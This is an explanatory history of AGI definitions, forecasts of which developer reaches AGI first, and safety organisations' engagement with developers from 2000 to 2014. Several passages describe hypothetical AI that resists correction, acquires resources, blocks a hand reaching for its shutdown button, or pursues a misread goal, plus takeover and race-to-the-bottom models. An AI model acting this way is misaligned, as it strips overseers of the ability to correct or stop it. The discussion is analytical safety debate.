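# Which AI developers are likely to reach artificial general intelligence first, and how safety organisations have tried to engage them

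## What it means to reach AGI first, and why safety organisations care who does

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers disagree about the exact definition and have no agreed way to tell when someone has built it. Several companies intend to build it. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Companies that train models at or near the highest capability of their time are called frontier developers or leading laboratories.

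Since about 2000, some people have feared that an AGI could cause a catastrophe if its developers could not control it. They were even more afraid of the superintelligence that might follow, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. They expected the developers' decisions to matter a great deal, so they tried to find out who the developers would be and to influence them. Safety organisations grew out of this concern. They are groups outside the developers that aim to reduce severe risks from AI.

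### Definitions of AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in essentially any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001 and suggested it for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel.

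OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives a much-quoted definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) raises two difficulties with this definition. Some activities that need intelligence, such as art, have no clear price. And a measure based on economic value might require companies to deploy the system, which law or custom could prevent even if the system could do the job.

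Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replace the single threshold with a series of levels. They rate a system on breadth (how many kinds of task it can do) and depth (how well it does them). Emerging AGI equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person over a wide range of tasks. Competent AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who can write English. Expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and the Exceptional and Superhuman levels lie above that. Physical tasks do not count, and a system can qualify by demonstrating its abilities, even if it is not used commercially.

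In 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its competitors at the Emerging level. They also placed other people's definitions of AGI on their scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 already were AGI, because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues class that standard as Emerging AGI. Legg's usage fits Competent AGI, and OpenAI's threshold fits Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. People who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree about what a particular model can do.

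Forecasters need criteria that a referee can apply, and the forecasting site Metaculus has some of the most concrete. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a copy from February 2026, lists the conditions for Metaculus's main question on the date of the first general AI system. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to expose it. It must also be able to direct a robot in assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, and reach a fixed accuracy on programming problems.

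Whether OpenAI has reached AGI depends on which of these standards is used. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which can operate ordinary computer software on a user's behalf. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was right by the standard of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, under which AGI had arrived about three years earlier, but wrong by the Metaculus standard. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in early December 2026, with an estimate of April 2030.

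It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch results omitted one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, which is the evidence most relevant to the Charter. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a more basic objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

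High test scores have not settled whether a model is AGI either. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the second mode, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, but it wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

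### Four meanings of "first"

Reaching AGI first can mean being the first to have an AGI internally, announce one, release one, or pass a test that others accept. Different developers may reach these milestones in different years.

Having AGI inside the company comes first and is the hardest stage for outsiders to see. Axios reported that OpenAI held Astra back for extra safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities might reach the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety rules. The company therefore had the model for some time before any customer did. Three days after the launch, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that an OpenAI executive considered the work on AGI 80% complete and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's view that AGI had already arrived.

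Announcing AGI is easy, and companies have commercial reasons to do it. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, said Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently described the term in much the same way. Traders in prediction markets distinguish between announcing AGI and developing it. The Information reported that the two largest markets gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while traders on Manifold, a play-money market, favoured Google DeepMind to develop it first. Alphabet also led in Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025).

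Release is easier to observe, but it happens in stages. A limited set of organisations could use Astra before paying ChatGPT subscribers could. The company that first releases a capability also doesn't always get credit for it. Brockman treated computer use as the possible start of the AGI era, but Anthropic had offered a trial version of a computer-using agent in 2024, as Fortune (2026) noted.

An agreed test would settle whether a developer had reached AGI, and a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI came close to having one for several years. Under an arrangement dating from 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the attempts to make this workable. An agreement from 2023 tied AGI to systems able to earn the maximum profit OpenAI's early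 investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the two companies decided that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. In April 2026, before any panel had to rule, they agreed new payment terms that applied whatever OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed a replacement for the 2023 levels. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They would test a system on private tasks for each faculty, have an independent party audit the results, and compare the scores with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. This is an easier standard than the 2023 levels, which compare systems with skilled adults. They find large gaps in the tests available for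 attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims of AGI, observes that the 2023 levels have no fixed procedure for revision and that certification remains tied to the company that wrote them.

For safety, it probably matters most who first has AGI internally, because a developer can use a system for further AI research long before selling it. Outsiders mostly see announcements, releases and benchmark scores, and have to infer what developers have internally.

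### Why the first developer might matter most

Safety organisations care who reaches AGI first partly because mistakes in an AGI may be hard to undo. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sets out the standard argument. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, because these make it more likely to achieve that goal. A system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction, and would tend to succeed if it were much more capable than the people correcting it. On this view, the crucial decisions come before the system is switched on, and they fall to the staff of whichever developer reaches AGI first.

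The other reason is that a lead might grow. If an AI system can do AI research, its developer can use it to develop a better system, which can do the research better still. Writers call a rapid process of this kind an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. He used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a technological lead large enough for its owner to dominate the world.

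Progress does not have to be that sudden for a lead to matter. If a follower repeats everything the leader does six months later, and AI systems then speed up research tenfold, the follower will be behind in capability by what used to be five years of progress. This assumes that the follower cannot buy, copy or steal the leader's results any sooner, and much of the disagreement is about whether it can. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could gain a decisive lead even under gradual progress, though he relied on historical analogies and called the case at best one argument among many.

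A lead also gives a developer time to be careful. A developer six months ahead can spend three of them on testing and still be first, whereas a developer one week ahead cannot. Researchers had formally modelled this problem by 2013. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that democracies need a healthy lead to have a margin for error. OpenAI accepted the point in its Charter, promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Under this wording, OpenAI would judge both how close a rival is and whether it deserves help.

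### The case that capabilities spread

Many people reject the idea that one project will win. According to Kokotajlo, who goes on to answer them, they expect something closer to the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many projects and techniques spreading between them through trade and theft. The leading project would always have rivals close behind, and those rivals could band together against it. People who hold this view often cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

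Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion. Everitt and colleagues report several of his objections. He argues that a dog which thought faster would still lose at chess, so speed alone need not produce greater intelligence. He also sees no reason why self-improvement should take off at human-level ability, and thinks each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Everitt and colleagues judge these arguments far from conclusive. They reply that an AGI might surpass people in the quality of its thinking as well as in its speed. They answer the doubt about human-level ability by arguing that an AGI's hardware and software can both be redesigned, whereas people can redesign only their mental "software", by learning, and that this could allow unusually quick development. But they find little consensus on the question.

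News from 2026 is mixed on whether a lead in AI would last. In early November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model running on a laptop, could read and modify the internal parameters of neural networks, which only frontier models such as Astra had previously done. The skill had spread quickly, though it is a narrow one. The same page reported Anthropic's warning that it was "very close" to AI capable of improving itself, at which point a lead might start to grow. Forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 5% chance that an AI company would dominate the economy five years after AGI, but fewer than a hundred people had answered.

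If one developer is going to pull far ahead of the others, a safety organisation can do a great deal by influencing a few people at a few companies. If several rivals are always close behind, one company's restraint achieves much less, because another company will soon build the same system without that restraint. Rules that bind every developer then become more valuable.

### Safety organisations and their methods

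Safety organisations do several kinds of work, and many do more than one. Research institutes study how to make advanced AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, for example, worked on the mathematical foundations of reliable AI systems. Funders pay for such work, and the largest has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Evaluators such as METR, which has also published a short survey of AGI definitions, test what models can do and how they behave. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which also makes grants, address governments and the public.

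Engagement refers to safety organisations' attempts to change what developers do, whether friendly or hostile. Safety organisations and their supporters have argued with AI researchers, invested in companies, made grants, taken board seats and sent people to work inside the laboratories. They have also tested models, pressed for written commitments, published ratings, protested outside offices and lobbied for laws.

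## 2000 to 2011: small projects, and a safety institute that planned to build AGI itself

In the 2000s few people were trying to build AGI, and most of them worked in small groups with little money. *AGI*, a researcher's online list of such projects, includes Pei Wang's NARS, which was meant to explain reasoning, learning and planning with one theory, and Stan Franklin's LIDA, an agent for the US Navy that communicated by email. Many people who took AGI seriously thought a group this small might build it first.

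The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013) was the earliest of the safety organisations, and it came to share this view. For much of the 2000s it intended to build the first AGI itself, to ensure that it would be safe.

### Why a small team might get there first

The case for small teams assumes that AGI needs only a few new insights, which a handful of people can find as readily as a large company can. It also assumes that the finished program can improve itself, and so do work that would otherwise take thousands of engineers. If both are true, staff and money matter little. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the typical scenario, in which a small team's program goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. People called this a "brain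 in a box in a basement".

The scenario's best-known advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Institute. He debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008 and before an audience in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges.

Yudkowsky took his evidence from biology. The design of the human brain has to fit into the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which he thought was junk. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people but do no science, and the five million years since the two lines split left little time for complex new machinery to evolve. He concluded that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference to ability. Judging by what cognitive science had already explained, he guessed that AGI needed about ten more major insights, and probably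 fewer than a hundred. He therefore thought the main task was to find bright enough researchers and leave them alone. He was not very afraid of government projects, because governments tended to demand a progress report within two years.

Hanson thought that a mind's power came mostly from how much it knew. He compared a mind to New York, and argued that a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people because a city depends on a great many people doing specific things. Similarly, a program in a basement would start with almost none of the knowledge that people have accumulated.

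Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

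The two men also disagreed about Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. Its progress slowed and then stopped. Lenat decided that it contained too little knowledge, and he went on to build Cyc, a huge store of hand-entered knowledge. Hanson agreed with Lenat's diagnosis. Yudkowsky pointed out that after many years Cyc had not made rapid progress either.

Later events mostly favoured Hanson on this point. The leading systems of the 2020s learned from vast amounts of human writing, and training them took enormous computing power. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of the debate, judged that Yudkowsky had "way overrated" clever algorithms compared with resources. Hanson had thought the basement scenario unlikely but still worth guarding against, and said that Yudkowsky seemed a good person to work on it.

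### The Singularity Institute's plan

Yudkowsky at first thought that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he proposed spreading the work by starting an open-source AI project and encouraging an industry to grow around it, with cheaper software development as the selling point. This would lead to a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it was more intelligent. He set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005, because he wanted to finish before nanotechnology made it possible to wipe out humanity in a war.

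He founded the Institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, then added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. He now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. The Institute intended to have a private research team design it instead of using open-source methods, and kept the original strategy as a fallback.

In July 2001 someone on a mailing list asked why the Institute didn't recruit ten or twenty part-time volunteers from the open-source community. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the Institute might share the development of some tools, but that the AI itself was different because it would need "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team".

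At first the Institute wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. By about 2003 it considered the AI's goals the central problem, and it aimed to build a "Friendly AI", one whose goals were reliably good for people, before anyone else built an unfriendly one. A careful small team had a reason to try if a small team could build AGI and someone was going to build it sooner or later.

The Institute never came close to building AGI. When Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff in February 2011, it was spending about $500,000 a year. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff were still laying the theoretical groundwork, for instance by asking how a program could keep rewriting itself without changing its overall goal. They thought that building AGI might cost several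 million dollars a year once they had the right groundwork and team.

Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but doubted that this team could prevent it. He wanted to see patents, publications or products. The staff answered that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had begun a programming language called Flare and then decided that it solved the wrong problem. They were also reluctant to release anything that might help other people build AGI. In his June 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky likewise said that the Institute would keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. Secrecy made sense if the Institute was racing other developers, but it left outsiders with little evidence that the Institute could build AGI first.

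By 2011, it was unclear how firmly the Singularity Institute still held to the plan. Its *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) covers research on Friendly AI, recruitment, an annual conference with about 1,000 attendees and the online community LessWrong, but includes no project to build an AI. But in a video first posted that year, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one.

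Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had argued against the plan since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) argues that it was a mistake even given what people knew at the time. A small team could not have been confident that it had found every hidden safety problem, so it would have had to either leave its system off, making the work pointless, or switch it on recklessly. Success would also have given a few people power over the whole world, which most of the world would not have agreed to. Dai adds that the plan predictably encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

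Commenters replying to Dai disputed that last claim in particular. One doubted that DeepMind's founders had ever seen the Institute as a competitor, since their technical approach was very different. This commenter thought Yudkowsky may have hastened AGI by drawing attention to it, which he could have done without planning to build it. They defended the plan as bad but better than the alternatives, and still believed that superintelligence would need ideas more than computing power. Another commenter, who had spent years among MIRI's researchers, remembered their strategy as doing technical research, building a public field of study and improving the judgement of key decision-makers. Dai's objection about confidence is his strongest point, because it applies however easy the technical problem turns out to be.

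### OpenCog and Shane Legg's alternative

The Institute did help to start one attempt at AGI, an open-source project called OpenCog that aimed at AI "at the human level and beyond". Its originator, Ben Goertzel, was the Institute's director of research and also ran Novamente, a small AI company, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* names the Institute and Novamente as founding sponsors. From January 2008 the Institute paid for one full-time engineer and one part-time developer. That summer Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a related biology project, according to Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008). OpenCog was therefore closer to the open-source strategy that Yudkowsky had dropped than to the closed team he had chosen instead.

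Goertzel also believed that a small group could succeed. He wrote in *What would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010) that he had "a recipe for creating a human-level thinking machine", starting with a virtual toddler, and that existing computers were powerful enough to run it. But he lacked the money to pay a team.

But Goertzel rejected the Institute's reasons for secrecy and control. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he reconstructed its argument as follows. An advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably improve itself very quickly. It would probably become a superhuman system with values unlike ours and no reason to keep people around. On this argument, its values would probably differ from ours because most possible minds have values unlike ours. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises, but did not accept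 the premises. OpenCog continued for years without producing an AGI.

Shane Legg had already proposed a different role for the Institute in a 2009 blog post, written before he co-founded DeepMind. He said that betting on a single, heavily constrained design meant "almost certain failure", and suggested that the Institute act more like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams and replace those that made no progress with teams that had new ideas. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. When one team began to make serious progress, the Institute would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

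Legg's scheme did not require anyone to know in advance which approach would work, which was an advantage in 2009, when nobody did. But it could succeed only if safety could be added to a design late on, which the Institute thought very unlikely. The parent organisation, which nobody set up, would also have needed enough control over its most successful team to slow it down just when its work had become most valuable.

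### Two surveys of AGI researchers

Other AGI researchers doubted that money would decide the matter. In March 2009 Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, an AGI conference in Washington. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and only two were researchers at major corporations.

The survey asked when AI would reach various milestones, and whether $100 billion a year in funding would bring them closer. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the money shifted the predictions by only a few years, though a typing error had reduced the sum to $1 billion on some forms. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers. Some expected large sums to turn scholars into administrators. Several preferred modest grants to groups with different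 approaches, much as Legg did, and pointed to the failure of Japan's well-funded Fifth Generation project. The respondents would have benefited from more funding, so they were probably sincere. But they were wrong about its importance, because from about 2020 the leading developers were those that could pay for huge amounts of computing power.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the full survey results. The survey asked how likely a bad outcome was if AGI was built first by an open-source project, the US military or a private company. It did not ask who was likely to build it first. Opinions differed widely, but only four people gave the same answer for all three, so most respondents already thought it mattered who built AGI first.

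The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, asked directly about who would be first. It polled participants at a conference on machine intelligence on 16 January 2011 and received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Participants gave a probability that each of these would develop it first:

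- industry
- academia
- the military or government
- a small independent group or individual
- an open-source project
- other

Participants gave industry, academia and the military the highest probabilities, with no statistically significant difference between them. They generally gave small groups and open-source projects lower probabilities, so they found the basement scenario less plausible than Yudkowsky did. One participant said that governments draw on industry and academia anyway, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a state would quickly take over a breakthrough if it looked strategically important. Suggestions under "other" included the finance industry and an accident in a project that was not aiming at AGI.

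Sandberg and Bostrom warned against relying on these results. The participants had chosen to attend the conference, some had come in groups that probably shared opinions, and only eight worked mainly in AI and robotics. With so few replies, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people rated the three equally. The categories also overlapped, since a start-up with outside investors could count as either industry or a small independent group. This matters because some of the leading developers began as start-ups of that kind.

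### The call of May 2011

Four months later, on 10 May 2011, Karnofsky discussed which organisations to watch in a phone call with Jaan Tallinn and Dario Amodei. Tallinn was a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky had told the institute's staff that he wanted to talk to him. Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was then a physicist. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited a paraphrased transcript together.

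Amodei raised the possibility that "Google or Facebook or someone in that area" might, within a few years, produce insights that changed people's view of intelligent systems. He wondered whether the Institute's work would still be relevant if that happened. Tallinn thought such companies were unlikely to produce these insights, "with the possible exception of Google which actually is working on AGI". He would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups instead. Earlier in the call, Tallinn had quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. At the Oxford conference where the January poll took place, Looks had urged AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying".

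Karnofsky and Tallinn continued their discussion by email for six weeks. Karnofsky expected people working with specialised AI tools to make the Institute's research obsolete before anyone built an AGI. Tallinn replied that developers would use an early AGI as a programmer on their own project, because software teams are always short of good programmers. He put the chance of AGI within two decades at 10% or more, which Karnofsky did not find unreasonable.

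Amodei was more accurate about the large companies. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind most of the leading language models, and Facebook built a major AI laboratory. Tallinn had made an exception for Google, though, and he was right that start-ups would matter. DeepMind, in which he invested, had a neuroscientist, Demis Hassabis, among its founders, and OpenAI and Anthropic also began as new organisations. But none of the three remained a leading developer on a small budget. DeepMind sold itself to Google, and the other two came to rely on large technology companies for money and computing power.

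## 2010 to 2014: persuading AGI researchers, and the sale of DeepMind to Google

In 2012 the Singularity Institute tried to persuade other AGI developers to change course. Luke Muehlhauser, hired the previous September and by then its executive director, debated in writing with Ben Goertzel of OpenCog and Pei Wang of Temple University, the designer of NARS. Meanwhile, two of the Institute's donors were funding DeepMind, a London start-up that sold itself to Google in 2014.

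### Two debates with AGI researchers

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel seemed to agree that AGI was likely this century, that it might destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012) started from the same points, which Wang accepted depending on what "AGI" meant. Muehlhauser then concluded that researchers should speed up work on safety and slow down work on capabilities, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. He said almost all the money and effort in AGI was going into capabilities.

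Wang told him this was wrong. In his view, an intelligent system is one that adapts to its surroundings when it has too little knowledge and too few resources. The goals of such a system change with experience, so its designers can't fix them in advance. Its safety would depend mainly on how people educated it, which they would have to learn by working with "baby AGIs". He compared asking for a guaranteed safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who would never become criminals. Wang also thought banning research because of imaginary risks could do as much damage as risky research. He added that AGI researchers had ignored Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI because nobody had bothered to criticise it.

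Muehlhauser replied that an AGI might change its intermediate goals but would have a reason to protect its final ones. He also thought that much safety work could start without an AGI, such as finding out what people want. He asked whether Wang would also favour research to make bird flu deadlier, on the grounds that more research brings more safety. Wang did not answer directly, but said that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to justify asking other researchers to slow down.

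A reader of the debate pointed out, in reply to Wang, that if raising an AGI is like raising a child, but with far less certainty about the result, that is a good reason not to try. Wang's reasons for doubting that early safety research would work were not reasons to continue capabilities research. He was right about education, though. The leading companies in 2026 shape their models' behaviour mostly through training, and have learned a great deal about safety from the models themselves.

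Goertzel complained that the Institute had never published a proper argument for its "Scary Idea", that an AGI without a provably Friendly design would almost certainly kill everyone. He said that Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, had defended this claim in a class at Rutgers University in 2010 by pointing out that most possible minds would be unfriendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to pick a mind at random. He wanted to build a roughly human-like mind with friendly-looking goals, raise it with care and integrate it into society. By his account, Salamon then retreated to saying that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He had similar arguments with several others from the Institute, including Yudkowsky.

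Goertzel asked the Institute to disown the claim, defend it rigorously or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser more or less chose the last option. He said the view was common at the Institute, but nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him, and he intended to write one. This was a missed opportunity, because Goertzel had also said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out a much fuller case two years later, but Goertzel carried on with OpenCog.

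The two men also disagreed about whether a very intelligent system could have a very stupid goal, such as rearranging every molecule in the universe into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Bostrom had argued that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any goal. Goertzel replied that this might be true in principle, but that the important question was which combinations were likely in practice. He expected a real superintelligence to drift away from a goal like that, though he admitted he had no rigorous argument for this either.

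In his last message, in May 2012, Goertzel observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of public hysteria. Muehlhauser therefore had to meet a much higher standard than the people he was trying to persuade. Even if he had fully persuaded them, it would have achieved little, because neither OpenCog nor NARS turned out to be close to leading the field.

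### MIRI's critics ask who it should be talking to

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of MIRI, as the Institute was now called: Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, by then a biophysics postdoc there. Karnofsky said that he and the other two often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was. MIRI later published a summary of their disagreements and its 62-page edited transcript.

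Yudkowsky had "never held out much hope" for approaching a random project that was about to destroy the world and showing it useful safety results. He thought the project would need to have worked from the beginning with far more concern for safety than any AI project then showed, though it did not have to be MIRI's own. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, which engineers design very differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about how it will behave.

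Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later a developer could add it. Building safety in from the start would take the least technical work but much more outreach, because someone would have to persuade the developers before they began. So MIRI could either do enough research to let developers add safety late, or put more effort into persuasion. Yudkowsky doubted that the first option existed. He thought that a Friendly AI could include parts of someone else's system, but that nobody could add a Friendly design to a finished system.

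Amodei tested this by asking whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system as good as the human visual cortex, if someone, probably Google, built one within 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky was mostly happy with that, as long as the system learned statistically and only perceived things. He worried more about components that chose actions, and most about any that could change the AI's own code, because one mistake there could permanently alter the AI's purpose.

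They also disagreed about whether a dangerous AI would reveal itself early. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way to make them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it stops making anyone happy. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI that confused happiness with smiles would understand the world too poorly to become that powerful. Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would first fail for similar reasons.

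Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference, and that its programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood its goal. An AI can correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but nothing it observes will show it that its goal is wrong. This is a good reply to Amodei, because the failures he was counting on come from false beliefs.

They discussed the problem of building an AI that can rewrite itself but will let people switch it off. Steinhardt proposed an AI that achieves as much as it can while always obeying a rule to stop when it receives a shutdown signal. Yudkowsky asked what it would do if it saw a hand reaching for the button. Steinhardt agreed that it would block the hand, since the rule covers only what happens after the signal arrives. He thought researchers would have to solve several other problems before this one.

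Steinhardt expected commercial developers to work on giving AI systems the right goals, because they would want systems to do things too complicated to specify by hand. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt first said he knew of nobody, then mentioned programs that infer a driver's goals by watching the driving. Yudkowsky predicted that the gap would still be there in 30 years. But in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Yudkowsky had said, though, that learning simple preferences would not be enough for a system that thinks in concepts as abstract as ours.

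Karnofsky asked whether MIRI was addressing the right people. He thought making AI safe was far too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky and needed a large academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky thought somebody would know how to build an AGI five years before everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser shared the worry that published safety research would help people build AGI.

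Karnofsky replied that scientists and governments usually cooperate once they recognise that a technology is dangerous. Amodei agreed, pointing out that NASA took asteroids seriously and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund some synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky thought politicians could just about understand the dangers of biotechnology, but not those of AI.

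Karnofsky advised spending more time with Steinhardt's colleagues, who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics were interested in MIRI. Muehlhauser was puzzled, because engaging academics was already a large part of his job. Steinhardt and Amodei thought he was engaging the wrong ones, and Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. Muehlhauser had himself said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning". If so, machine-learning researchers were the people to reach. Karnofsky was right, since those researchers went on to build all the leading systems.

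### A model of the race

Persuading one developer may not help if its rivals gain from being careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk mathematically. The Future of Humanity Institute published it in the same month as MIRI's meeting.

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can easily win by neglecting safety if µ is low, but gains little from doing so if µ is high, because capability then decides who wins.

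A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs the same.

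Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

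With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, this gives s = 1/2, so half of all races end in disaster even though each team is doing the best it can for itself.

The probability of disaster depends on what the teams know:

- With no information, it is 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and 0 otherwise.
- If each team knows only its own capability, let K = en − e + 1. The probability is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ is less than K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
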